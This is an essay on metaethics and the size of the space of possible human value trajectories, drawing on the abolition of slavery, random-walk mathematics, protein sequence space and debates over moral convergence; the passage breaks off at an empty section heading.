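# Can humanity explore all the ways its values might develop?

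## What it means to explore the future of human values

Over the past few centuries, much of the world has come to reject practices that earlier generations took for granted, such as slavery, and there is no reason to think human values have stopped changing. Whether humanity can explore all the ways its values might still develop is a question in ethics and in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. The question matters in practice because some choices about values may be hard to reverse. People would want to know the alternatives before making such a choice, but there may be too many to know.

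### The case of slavery

Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic as slaves. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* estimates that 10 to 15% of them died on the voyage. John Newton, a deeply religious man, was one of the traders. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no scruples about his work at the time and looked back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 and chattel slavery in 1833. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) try to explain what caused both decisions.

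A value system is what a person or society holds to be good, right or worth wanting, together with the priorities among these. A value trajectory is the sequence of value systems a person or society passes through. Newton, for example, had one value system as a young man and a different one in old age. His values changed partly through reflection, which is the revision of one's values through argument, information and experience. Reflection that went on long enough might reach an endpoint, a value system that its holders would no longer change however much more they reflected. Most people today would be astonished if any such endpoint did not include opposition to slavery, but their astonishment is a product of the trajectory they are on.

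Suppose ancient Athens, Ming China and the Ottoman Empire would each have come to reject slavery, given enough reflection. That would be convergence, in which different starting points, or different ways of reflecting, lead to the same endpoint. The alternative is path dependence, in which the endpoint depends on the order of earlier steps and on accidents along the way. The historian Christopher Brown leans towards path dependence. He told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, that slavery was the norm for most of history and that its abolition was very unlikely. He knows of no slaveholding society that gave up slavery because it had had enough of it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the British abolition campaign to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

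80,000 Hours also infers that abolition was not inevitable, because a lasting effort to ban slavery began only once and an inevitable development should have started in several places. This inference is weaker than it looks, because once the British movement had spread across the world, no society remained in which a second one could arise independently. The absence of a lasting movement in the millennia before 1700 does support Brown's claim, though he concedes that nobody can prove or disprove it.

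Reflection alone did not bring about abolition. The philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition as a model of moral change, and *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that his account leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. Brown says that ideals were not enough until abolition also felt useful to important people. Many kinds of causes shape how a society's values develop, and those values can change a great deal without anybody having thought the change through.

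Some steps may also be final. Lock-in is the fixing of values or institutions so that later revision is practically impossible. MacAskill compares it to the cooling of molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it sets (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but afterward they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set. Under this definition, values can be locked in even if nothing prevents these actors from adopting others, as long as they are very unlikely to do so.

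### Changing one's beliefs and changing what one values

Many changes in moral opinion are changes in belief about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Shared evidence would end their disagreement. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, willing to adjust their views and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts.

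Defences of slavery mixed factual claims with values. Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature is largely a claim about what those people are like, and it is false. No discovery about captives' abilities or feelings would refute the later view that one may enslave people of another faith, so someone who gives up that view has changed what they value. The treatment of farmed animals similarly raises both a factual question about whether chickens feel pain and a question of values about how heavily their pain should weigh against cheap meat.

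Agreement can mislead as much as disagreement, because people who value different things for their own sake often want the same means. Forethought gives the example of two theories of wellbeing. On the first, a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and on the second, to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. Followers of both theories value good physical health, but only as a means. If they had far more power to shape lives, followers of the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which followers of the second would regard as a loss. Today's broad consensus on health, wealth and autonomy is therefore poor evidence that people's values will stay close together as they develop.

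### Arguing, simulating and living

Exploring a value trajectory means learning what it is like and whether it is good. The easiest way to do this is by argument. Someone states a value system, works out what it implies, and looks for contradictions or consequences that nobody could accept. This takes little more than time and attention, but it can miss a great deal. Medieval lawyers in the Latin tradition already regarded slavery as a violation of natural law, as Brown notes, but they continued to treat it as an established convention among nations. An argument may also show that a value system is coherent without showing whether any society could live by it.

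Argument may also fail to convey what living by a value system would be like. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives two standard examples. Nobody knows what durian tastes like before trying it, and other parents' testimony cannot tell people what it will be like to be themselves after having a child. According to the same entry, some scholars reply that testimony can be enough for a rational decision. They must be right for many purposes, since people who were never enslaved can learn from former slaves that slavery is terrible. The reply is less convincing for value systems that no one has yet lived by, because no one can testify about what living by them is like.

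An explorer could run a detailed computer simulation of people who hold a given value system, to see how they fare and what they come to think of it. No one can do this yet. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay defending moral anti-realism, describes a hypothetical person who sets up copies of their younger self, lets each copy meet the same philosophers in a different order, and reads the copies' reports. Forethought thinks advanced AI could let each person run billions of such reflections, each covering millions of years.

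Running the simulations would take computing power, and if the models were detailed enough to have experiences, the simulated people might suffer. The essay points out that they might also not want to take part. It lists choices the designer cannot avoid, such as whether the simulated person has company and whether there is any urgent cause to care about, each of which could influence the outcome. The results may therefore reflect the simulation's set-up as much as the value system. They also have to make sense to the person who asked for them. Forethought compares this difficulty to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

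The remaining way is to live by the value system. John Stuart Mill called such attempts experiments in living. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life was the model case, a valid test that could give evidence against a conception of the good. Mill's father educated him on Jeremy Bentham's principles, and at twenty Mill fell into a depression that those principles had not led him to expect. Schliesser (2024) remarks in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* on how first-personal this kind of test is.

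Living by a value system has strengths as a way of exploring it, but also serious limitations. John Newton lived by one for years and found nothing wrong with it, though the enslaved people in the hold of his ship could have told him what was wrong. Living by a value system is also the most demanding way to explore it, because it takes years or generations and much of the harm can fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. It may also change the person judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love, that alter a person's core preferences and life goals. If living by a value system tends to make people approve of it, their approval is weak evidence that it is good.

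### What the explorer is looking for

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. If it is true, exploring is a search for the correct answer, and one successful search could in principle serve everyone. Moral anti-realists deny such facts, but many still think people can be mistaken about values in a sense that matters to them. The *Rabbit Hole* essay explains this through a person's "idealized values", those the person would hold if perfectly wise and informed. On this view, exploring is a way to find out what one would endorse under those conditions.

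According to the essay, a person may not always have a set of idealized values to discover. If small differences in how they reflect would lead them to very different conclusions, nothing about them determines which values are theirs, and at some point they have to commit to some. This affects when to stop exploring, because a realist can hope to recognise the correct answer, while an anti-realist may get no such signal. It also limits how far people can delegate the work, since the values one person would endorse on reflection may not suit another.

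Neither realism nor anti-realism settles whether human values will converge. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* gives the example of an anti-realist follower of Kant who might expect all humans to reach the same ideals, and of a realist who might expect human values to remain irreconcilable even though one set of them is true. So people can ask, without deciding between the two views, whether human values could develop in too many ways to explore. Realists need only read "good" as "correct", and anti-realists as "what one would endorse".

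### The argument that some trajectories must go unexamined

The argument has three premises:

1. The value trajectories that differ in ways that matter far outnumber those that anyone could examine.
2. Nothing cheaper than examining trajectories shows which of them deserve it.
3. Examining them uses up time, resources or options.

It follows that people must leave some trajectories unexamined and that someone must choose which, without knowing what the rejected ones contained.

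The claim about numbers depends on which differences matter. Two futures that differ only in table manners can be counted as one. But it is hard to tell early on which differences will stay small. Forethought gives the example of two people who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be near each other, whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

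The premise most open to doubt is that no easy guide exists, and the history of slavery offers evidence on both sides. Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it an unalterable fact, so evidently nothing had pointed them towards a world without it. Yet there were signs, since enslaved people escaped and rebelled, and Brown reads the long series of justifications for slavery as proof that somebody was questioning it. Asking which practices needed the most excuses would have pointed an observer in 1700 towards slavery. Such signs are missing where the victims cannot protest, and Forethought gives the examples of farmed chickens, and of digital minds designed never to complain.

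The *Rabbit Hole* essay treats reflection as worthwhile only while the value of clearer values exceeds what people lose by not acting on the ones they have. People can't leave trajectories for later without losing something, because time spent examining one is unavailable for another, and an experiment that a whole society lives through may close off the alternatives. If nobody deliberately chooses which trajectories to explore, those who hold power at the time will choose by default.

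People who expect reflection to lead to only a few endpoints reject the claim that values could develop in too many ways for humanity to explore. They can accept that the trajectories are countless, because the differences along the way hardly matter if nearly all of them lead to the same few endpoints. Others reject the claim because they think explorers might be able to examine the whole space, given enough centuries and computing power. This hope underlies the long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. The proposal requires that little be lost by waiting.

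Advocates of local search, the practice of examining only options that differ a little from the present one, accept that the space is too large and that examining it takes a lot of effort. They dispute the premise that there is no easy guide, because closeness to what already works is one and the experience of neighbouring communities is another. A more radical reply is to accept all three premises but deny that much is lost if the conclusion is true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom the *Rabbit Hole* essay quotes, argues that a person's hypothetical future selves cannot tell them what to value unless they choose to let them. On that view, people would still have to decide what to value even after a complete survey of the trajectories.

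How much the argument proves also depends on two issues that affect all of these replies. First, some bad value systems may be traps that people are likely to adopt permanently after merely considering them, in which case exploring would put the explorer's own judgement at risk. Second, some imperfect guides may still be good enough to direct a search with limited resources.

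## The case that the space is too large

The first argument that values could develop in far more ways than anyone could examine is a simple count. Suppose 200 yes-or-no questions are enough to describe a value system. They might include whether people can wrong the dead, whether a promise still binds when breaking it would hurt nobody, whether equality matters for its own sake, and whether people have any duty to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Suppose also that any combination of answers is possible. Each question then doubles the number of possible value systems, so 200 questions give 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60.

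Humanity could not examine that many value systems one at a time. If ten billion people each examined a billion a second for 10^17 seconds, roughly the present age of the universe, they would have examined 10^36, with more than 10^24 remaining for each one examined.

Other ways of describing values give similar totals. A value system also includes priorities, and people who hold the same fifty values could rank them by importance in about 3 × 10^64 ways.

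There are even more possible trajectories, because the same changes can happen in different orders. A society that changes its answers to ten questions can do so in 3,628,800 orders. If it changes all 200 answers once each, there are about 8 × 10^374 orders. Many of these surely lead to the same result. But a society that gives up free speech before it begins to doubt its treatment of a minority will find it harder to hear that minority's complaints than a society that doubts first. If values are path dependent, the two societies may never end up with the same ones.

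### Ways of living that people cannot yet judge

A list of 200 questions can only contain questions that somebody has thought of. In *Transhumanist Values*, a paper about the movement that hopes to extend human capacities through technology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that the thoughts, feelings, experiences and activities open to human beings are presumably a tiny part of what is possible. He calls the present human way of being a "minute subspace" of what the laws of physics allow.

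Bostrom supports this with a survey of human limits. People live for seven or eight decades, and nobody knows what Beethoven or Goethe would have become with more time. Humans lack the sonar and magnetic sense that some animals have. No one can read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all perfectly. He also suggests that philosophers may have failed to settle the big traditional questions because humans are not clever enough.

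The same limits make it hard to judge what lies outside them. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophies or the subtleties of human relationships, and Bostrom thinks humans may be equally unable to understand beings with much greater capacities. If he is right, argument can reveal only part of the space, because people cannot reason well about goods they have no idea of. Simulation would be of limited help, since somebody with ordinary human faculties would still have to interpret the results.

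Bostrom uses a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis to answer the possible objection that goods no human can appreciate are no loss to humans. According to Lewis, a person's values are the things that person would wish to desire after getting to know them perfectly and thinking about them as clearly as possible. People can lack that knowledge of many things simply because they have never encountered them. They might therefore already value, in Lewis's sense, a good that nobody alive can imagine.

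Bostrom claims only that it is "not farfetched" that parts of the larger space are extremely valuable, and the comparison with chimpanzees supports no more than that. Humans can see what chimpanzees miss because humans can compare the two kinds of life, but no one with capacities beyond ours has yet compared human life with their own. The space of possible ways of being also differs from the space of value systems. A creature with sonar and a lifespan of a thousand years might still care mainly about its friends, its children and keeping its word. Bostrom gives good reason to think that the list of questions is incomplete, but he does not estimate how many important ones are missing.

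### Values that wander and do not come back

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, has roughly estimated the size of the space and described how values might get lost in it. He divides human values into a genetic part, which is fairly uniform and stable, and a cultural part, which varies more and changes slowly. He imagines superintelligent AI that does whatever humans want, and genetic engineering and brain implants that make both parts easy to alter. The AI would act on human values while also influencing them, which he compares to steering a self-driving car by a weather vane fixed to its front.

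He estimates that the space in which these values would move has about a billion dimensions, each a respect in which value systems can differ. He reasons that the genetic part must fit into the human genome and that the cultural part would mostly fit into books. His hunch is that values would drift randomly through this space, driven by fads and short-term convenience, until people held values that nobody today would recognise, even if people had endorsed each step. He puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50%.

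The mathematics of random walks shows how far such wandering would get. In the simplest case, a walker on a grid moves one unit at each step to a neighbouring point picked at random. Some steps cancel earlier ones, so the walker gets less far than they would in a straight line. The squared distance from the start equals the number of steps plus a contribution from every pair of steps. That contribution is positive if the two steps go the same way, negative if they go opposite ways, and zero if they are at right angles. The positive and negative cases are equally likely, so the contributions average out to zero. After n steps, the average squared distance is therefore n, and the typical distance is the square root of n. It takes about 100 steps to get ten units away and about 10,000 to get a hundred.

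This holds in any number of dimensions, but the chance of returning to the starting point depends on how many there are. The mathematician George Pólya proved in 1921 that the walker is certain to return in one or two dimensions and may never return in three or more. This is because after n steps the walker is somewhere in a region about √n across, which contains about √n points on a line, n in a plane, and n^1.5 in three dimensions. The chance that the walker is back at the start then is roughly one divided by the number of points.

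Adding up these chances over all future steps gives the expected number of returns. On a line or in a plane, the sum grows without limit. In three dimensions it is only about 0.52. About 34% of walkers ever return, which is lower than 0.52 because some return more than once. The chance of returning keeps falling as dimensions are added, and MathWorld's *Pólya's Random Walk Constants* gives it as 7.3% in eight. In a billion dimensions it is about one in two billion. That is almost exactly the chance that the second step undoes the first, since each point has two billion neighbours.

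*Random Walks and Electric Networks* points out that two random walkers who leave the same point and move independently will eventually meet again on a line or in a plane, but may not in three dimensions. Likewise, two communities whose values drifted apart at random in three or more dimensions could not count on further drift to reunite them.

Most people would be content with a return to values close to the original ones, even if they weren't exactly the same. The argument covers this case too, because in three or more dimensions a random walker eventually leaves any neighbourhood of its start for good. The exact number of dimensions hardly matters either. Dearnaley's estimate of a billion is probably too high, since much of the genome has to do with livers and bones, and many books repeat one another. But even if it were too high by a factor of a million, a thousand dimensions would remain,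 and the chance of an exact return would be about one in two thousand.

The 200-question model differs because it is finite. Suppose a society changes its answer to one randomly chosen question every year. After 500 years, it agrees with its original value system on about half of the questions, as it would if it had tossed a coin for each answer. It is certain to return to its original answers eventually, but this takes 2^200 years on average.

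The argument's weak point is its assumption that the steps are random. Even a slight pull back towards the start would limit how far the walker strays. If each step also undid 1% of the walker's distance from the start, the walker would typically stay within about seven units of it, however long the walk went on. Human nature may have exerted such a pull in the past, which is why Dearnaley worries about technology that can change human nature. He is also unsure which pattern to expect, and mentions stability, runaway change and oscillation as alternatives to random wandering.

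Recent history looks more like a steady trend than a random walk. Dearnaley himself says that values have moved fairly steadily for several centuries towards more equality and concern for a wider circle of beings. A steady trend carries values away from where they began even faster than a random walk, because the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square root. But a trend is also easier to anticipate, so people could examine where it leads without surveying the whole space.

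A random walk models values that change without anyone steering them. A society that kept a record of its changes and could still reverse them could retrace its steps, which a random walker in a billion dimensions has almost no chance of doing. Dearnaley's argument is therefore better evidence of what happens without exploration than of how much exploration could achieve. It does rule out the idea that humanity will eventually find the best values simply by letting its values change. A society that takes n steps visits at most n new value systems, and any number of steps it could take is tiny compared with 2^200.

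### Proteins that will never exist

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has made a similar argument about molecules. Proteins are chains of amino acids. Living things commonly use twenty kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) compares this number with the most proteins the universe could have made so far. The universe contains about 10^80 particles and is about 10^17 seconds old. If every particle had made a new protein in each Planck time, about 10^-43 seconds, they would have made 10^140 proteins by now. The universe would have to repeat its history about 10^120 times to make each protein once.

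Physicists call a system ergodic if, given enough time, it passes through all the states open to it. They often assume that a gas in a box is ergodic, which lets them work out its properties without knowing its past. Complex molecules are not ergodic on any relevant timescale. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Montévil and Kauffman conclude that "history enters" and that most complex things will never exist. In Edge's *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), Kauffman describes the universe as on a unique trajectory at every level of complexity above the atom. He extended the claim to society in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), writing that the universe will never make all possible organs, organisms or social systems.

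Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived. Even if each had held a different value system, they would have tried only about one in 10^49 of the combinations that 200 questions allow. They were also not a representative sample, because most people take their values from parents and neighbours. Humanity has therefore learned from experience about only a few crowded parts of the space, and those parts were set by accidents of history.

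Biology also suggests that it may be impossible to list all the ways values could develop. *Biocosmology* (2022) notes that scientists can count the sequences of amino acids but "cannot count the number of possible functions" that proteins might serve. Longo and colleagues argue that evolution keeps creating new niches, and with them new uses for old parts, which nobody could have listed beforehand. New questions about values arise in a similar way. Nobody could have held a view about online privacy before computer networks existed, and few eighteenth-century Britons would have listed the slave trade as an open question. If such questions keep multiplying, a count of value systems at any one time is too low.

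But the fact that history determines which possibilities become real does not show that the others were importantly different. Longo and colleagues give the example of glass. Molten glass can cool into a great variety of states, depending on how it cools, but the states are all very similar. Likewise, the human values that never developed might be very similar to the ones that did.

### How many of the differences matter

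Biologists have had this dispute about proteins themselves. There are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible proteins of 100 amino acids. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, call such numbers "straw men". They argue that in most positions it makes no difference which amino acid a protein has. Thousands of known protein segments that recognise short stretches of DNA do much the same kind of work but have almost no sequence in common. If all that matters is whether an amino acid attracts or repels water, the number of possible proteins falls to 2^100, about 10^30. If that matters only at the 33 or so positions on the surface, the number falls to 2^33, about 10^10.

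Dryden and colleagues then estimate how many sequences life could have tried. They start from 10^30 bacteria with 10^4 genes each and assume every gene is unique and turns into a new one every year for four billion years. This gives an upper limit of 4 × 10^43 sequences, far more than the number of proteins that differ in ways that matter. They conclude that life has quite plausibly explored every kind of working protein.

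Other researchers disagree. *CoHSI III* (2018) points out that real proteins are often much longer than 100 amino acids. A typical protein in archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, has 246, which allows about 10^74 sequences even with only two kinds of amino acid. *Percolation in protein sequence space* accepts that life may have tried up to 10^43 sequences but calls this infinitesimal beside the 10^400 possible for a medium-sized protein. A more recent review, *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, still treats the space as unimaginably large. The two sides mostly agree on how many sequences life has tried, but the number of possible sequences cannot settle their disagreement about which differences between sequences are worth counting.

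The count of value systems has the same weakness. Its 200 questions might include many that hardly affect how anyone lives, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has forgotten it. Removing half the questions would reduce the total from about 10^60 to about 10^30.

Answers to real value questions are also correlated. For example, someone who thinks that animals have rights is more likely to object to hunting. Suppose an observer who knew a person's earlier answers could guess the next one correctly nine times out of ten. The 200 answers would then contain as much uncertainty as 94 independent ones, and the effective number of value systems would still be 2^94, or about 10^28. If the observer guessed correctly 99 times out of 100, the uncertainty would equal that of 17 independent answers, and the effective number would fall to about 130,000. So correlation can make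 the space small enough to explore, but only if it is very strong.

People who share a culture may be nearly that predictable. But this is poor evidence about what is possible, because their answers may go together only for historical reasons. A survey in 1700 would have found that people who believed in natural law usually tolerated slavery, and later generations separated the two.

A more serious objection is that explorers may not have to examine whole combinations. Even if every combination of answers is possible, how good one answer is may not depend on the others. In that case explorers could take the 200 questions one by one and combine the best answers. They could also allow for interactions between two questions at a time. The 19,900 pairs of questions, with four combinations of answers each, make 79,600 cases. Taking the questions in threes gives about 10.5 million cases, still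 far fewer than 10^60.

The case that the space is too large to explore therefore depends on many values interacting at once, which they plausibly do. A duty to obey one's parents may be harmless in a society that admires gentleness and cruel in one that admires severity, and its effects also depend on whether children can leave home and whether anyone will take them in. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus makes much the same point about social arrangements. But nobody has shown that most values interact this much, and people often judge a practice such as torture without first settling the rest of their values.

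A large space of value systems does not necessarily make good ones hard to find. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* estimates that a protein of 300 amino acids has about 10^390 possible sequences and says that there will never be enough resources to make them all. Engineers can still improve a protein that does a job badly by looking among similar sequences for one that does it better. They rely on an observation by the biologist John Maynard Smith that natural selection could only work if functional proteins were neighbours of other functional proteins. If good value systems are also neighbours of one another, people could reach better ones without surveying the rest, though they might never learn of a much better one far away.

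### When small differences grow

Deciding which differences matter is harder for values than for proteins. A biologist can test whether two proteins do the same job, but there is no neutral test of whether two value systems are effectively the same. Whether one may eat pork, for example, is a trivial question to some people and a solemn one to others. When John Newton was a slave trader, he would have set aside the question of whether the trade was wrong. Anyone who sets a question aside as unimportant has to rely on values they already hold, and exploration should test those values.

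The best reply to the charge of triviality is that a difference in values that matters little now can matter a great deal later. People with different values often want the same means to their ends while they have little power, but with great power they could each remake the world to suit their own values. Forethought's case for divergence rests mainly on this argument. On this view, nobody can tell from present behaviour which questions are unimportant.

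The reply is sound, but it applies to some differences much more than to others. Two societies might both care about art and wilderness, with one giving art a weight of 51 and wilderness 49, and the other doing the reverse. While they are poor, both will want some of each. If they became immensely powerful, and each further unit of art or wilderness was worth as much as the one before, the first would devote everything to art and the second everything to wilderness. Although the two worlds would be completely different, the first society would lose only about 4%, by its own standard, if it had to accept the second society's world.

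The loss is much greater when one value system gives no weight to something another cares about. The world of undifferentiated bliss in Forethought's example might be nearly worthless to people who value satisfied preferences. The same is true when value systems disagree about which beings matter morally. A powerful society that gave no weight to the suffering of animals or digital minds could create vast numbers of these beings, so that a mistake once limited to a few farms would affect most of the minds in existence.

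What matters, then, is how many questions people cannot settle separately and would do great harm by answering wrongly. If there are 20, they allow about a million combinations, and a million people who each examined one a day would finish in roughly a day. With 40 such questions, the same people would need about 3,000 years, and with 60, about three billion. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth. Humanity cannot examine all 2^200 describable value systems one at a time, but the ones worth examining may still be within reach.

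Even the lowest of these figures is large if the only reliable test of a value system is to live by it. A society that tried a million value systems for one thirty-year generation each would need thirty million years.

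## The view that reflection ends in few places

A pack of 52 cards can be arranged in about 8 × 10^67 orders. Suppose someone finds two neighbouring cards in the wrong order, swaps them, and keeps doing this until no such pair remains. They could make the swaps in an enormous number of sequences, but every sequence ends with the same sorted pack, so nobody needs to examine the sequences to know the result.

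Some philosophers expect reflection on values to work in a similar way. If people keep correcting mistakes in their values, the order of the corrections might affect how long the process takes, but nearly everyone would arrive at one of a few endpoints. Before committing to a value system, humanity could then ignore most of the 2^200 describable ones and compare only the endpoints. The path would still matter to the people living through it, since a society that takes three centuries longer to give up slavery does enormous harm in the meantime.

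Whether reflection on values ends in few places depends on whether people share a standard for what counts as correcting a mistake. Similarly, a person who always sorts a pack of cards by the same rule will always end with the same order, but someone who sorts by suit first and someone who sorts by number first will end with different orders.

### Agreement under ideal conditions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have largely similar beliefs about what is good, right or reasonable under ideal conditions. They would all know the relevant facts, use the same concepts and have thought carefully about the arguments, and their judgement would be free of distorting influences, such as a slave trader's income from slavery. The claim mattered to Parfit because he believed that people can recognise moral truths by intuition. He accepted that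 this belief would be hard to defend if people in ideal conditions still disagreed deeply.

Parfit supported the claim mainly by comparing three ethical traditions that most philosophers regard as rivals. Consequentialists judge acts or rules by how good their results are. Followers of Kant ask which principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to follow, and contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three support the same principles, and he compared their followers to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

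Many philosophers in each tradition reject Parfit's version of it. Even if he was right about the three traditions, they would agree only on which acts are wrong. To find the principles with the best results, people must already know what makes results good, and they could disagree about that while accepting everything else he said.

Professional philosophers have spent more time reflecting on values than most people, and they have not converged. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, roughly a third favoured consequentialism, a third deontology (the family of views that includes Kant's) and a third virtue ethics, which starts from good character. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that such disagreement arose because secular ethics was still very young, belief in God having long kept moral reasoning from developing freely. He thought nobody could yet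 tell whether the subject would reach agreement as mathematics does. This is a fair point, but it makes his claim about convergence hard to test, because any agreement reached so early would be equally weak evidence.

### What facts and coherence rule out

Reflection can reduce the number of possible value systems without revealing any moral truths. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay on the long-term future of values, describes two ways this happens. One is that policies based on false beliefs tend to fail. Its example is the Chinese government advising Cuba's government to introduce market reforms. If markets are the best solution to some problem, governments that pay attention to results will eventually abandon the alternatives. A value system that depends on those alternatives is then unlikely to be an endpoint.

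The other reason for this view is that some values do not fit together. The essay illustrates this with a dispute between two ancient Confucian philosophers, Mencius, who held that human nature is good, and Xunzi, who held that it is bad. Confucians in general believed that people should follow the rites, a body of traditional ceremonies and manners. According to the essay, Xunzi's position makes sense because the rites can improve people whose nature is bad. It also makes sense to think that human nature is good and the rites are unnecessary, a position the essay loosely calls Taoist. The other two combinations are unstable. If people are naturally good, it is unclear why the rites should overrule their inclinations, and if they are bad and no rites can improve them, the standard for being good seems out of reach.

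Mencius would have disputed this, since he thought good tendencies need cultivation. But if the essay is right, coherence rules out two of the four combinations, which halves the number of possible value systems. Facts and coherence halve the number again each time they settle another question. To reduce 2^200 value systems to about 20 endpoints, they would have to settle all but four or five of the 200 questions. If they settled 150, about 10^15 endpoints would remain.

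Some of the unsettled questions might not matter. The essay suggests that the United States would be much the same country if its flag had slightly different colours. Other questions clearly matter, and according to the essay, facts and coherence probably can't settle them all. Two people could agree about every fact, hold coherent views, and still want opposite futures. One might think that preventing suffering is all that matters and conclude that it would be best if there were no life anywhere in the universe. The other might think that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows and that the universe should be full of happy beings.

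False beliefs can also survive if a society protects them. The essay allows for this by making an exception for value systems whose methods of self-correction are confused. A society that treats doubt as a sickness to be cured might never discover its mistake, so some endpoints of reflection could rest on errors that outsiders would easily recognise.

Even if there were only two endpoints, the choice between them would matter. The essay guesses that humanity is now close to the dividing lines between endpoints, so small changes in values could decide which one it reaches. If so, people would need to know which endpoint they were heading for, as well as examine the endpoints themselves.

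### The spread of liberal values

Others have looked for signs of convergence in history. In *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer replies to sceptics who say that genes and culture instil moral beliefs through emotion, which is no way to discover objective facts. He argues that these sceptics cannot explain why values have become more liberal over human history. He uses "liberal" broadly, for an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. He thinks values have moved this way because the outlook is objectively correct and humanity is gradually coming to recognise it. If he is right, societies that continue to reflect should keep moving towards the same view.

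Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which MacAskill co-wrote, offers three rival explanations. The first is that liberal values spread in a single great wave, and other values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. The second is that industrial economies reward liberal values, perhaps because societies that hold them grow faster. In that case the trend might stop if machines ever made human labour worthless. The third is that countries have an incentive to adopt one another's values because shared values make trade easier and war less likely.

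Pressure to conform can change what people sincerely believe. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced that he had received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. A survey would now show that Mormons agree with other Americans, but that agreement began with federal pressure.

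Forethought also doubts that the trend is as consistent as it looks. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Imprisonment has greatly increased. Societies celebrate the ways they have improved, while pointing out what has got worse often means defending an unpopular opinion. These examples do not refute Huemer's claim, which is about liberal values and not every kind of moral progress, but they do show that anyone extrapolating from history must decide which trends to count.

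None of the three rival explanations rules out Huemer's. Liberal values could be both correct and profitable, for example. But people would have become more liberal under any of these explanations, so the trend by itself gives little support to Huemer's.

### Replaying the history of life

Biologists have had a similar argument about what to infer when separate histories produce similar results. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the animals of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation about 500 million years old. He thought many of them belonged to groups that later died out, and that nobody could have predicted which groups would survive. He concluded that if life's history restarted from that point, it would take a different course and almost certainly never produce humans.

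Simon Conway Morris, whose work on these fossils Gould had described, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected examples of species that had evolved the same features separately. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight. Conway Morris argued that evolution keeps producing the same designs because only a few work well, and that something like human intelligence was therefore always likely to appear.

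The octopus eye shows how hard it is to interpret such examples. Octopuses and vertebrates build their eyes with some of the same genes, inherited from a common ancestor, so the two cases are only partly independent. Their eyes also differ in detail. The light-sensitive cells point toward the incoming light in octopuses and away from it in humans, which leaves humans with a blind spot. And a list of features that evolved repeatedly leaves out features that evolved only once, such as human language. A list of values that many societies share has the same three problems.

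An experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski suggests that Gould and Conway Morris were each right about different features. In 1988 Lenski set up twelve populations of the same strain of bacteria in identical conditions and kept them apart. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth. But after more than 30,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the liquid they lived in, when oxygen was present. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that they had restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. The ability evolved again, but only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, apparently because an earlier mutation had made it possible.

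Values may be similarly mixed. Every society needs its members to keep most promises and not to kill each other at will, so it is unsurprising that almost all societies have these rules. Concern for wild animals or for people who will live in a thousand years may be more like feeding on citrate, because a society develops it only if the right things happen first. Widespread agreement about the first kind of value would then be poor evidence about the second.

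### What surveys of values show

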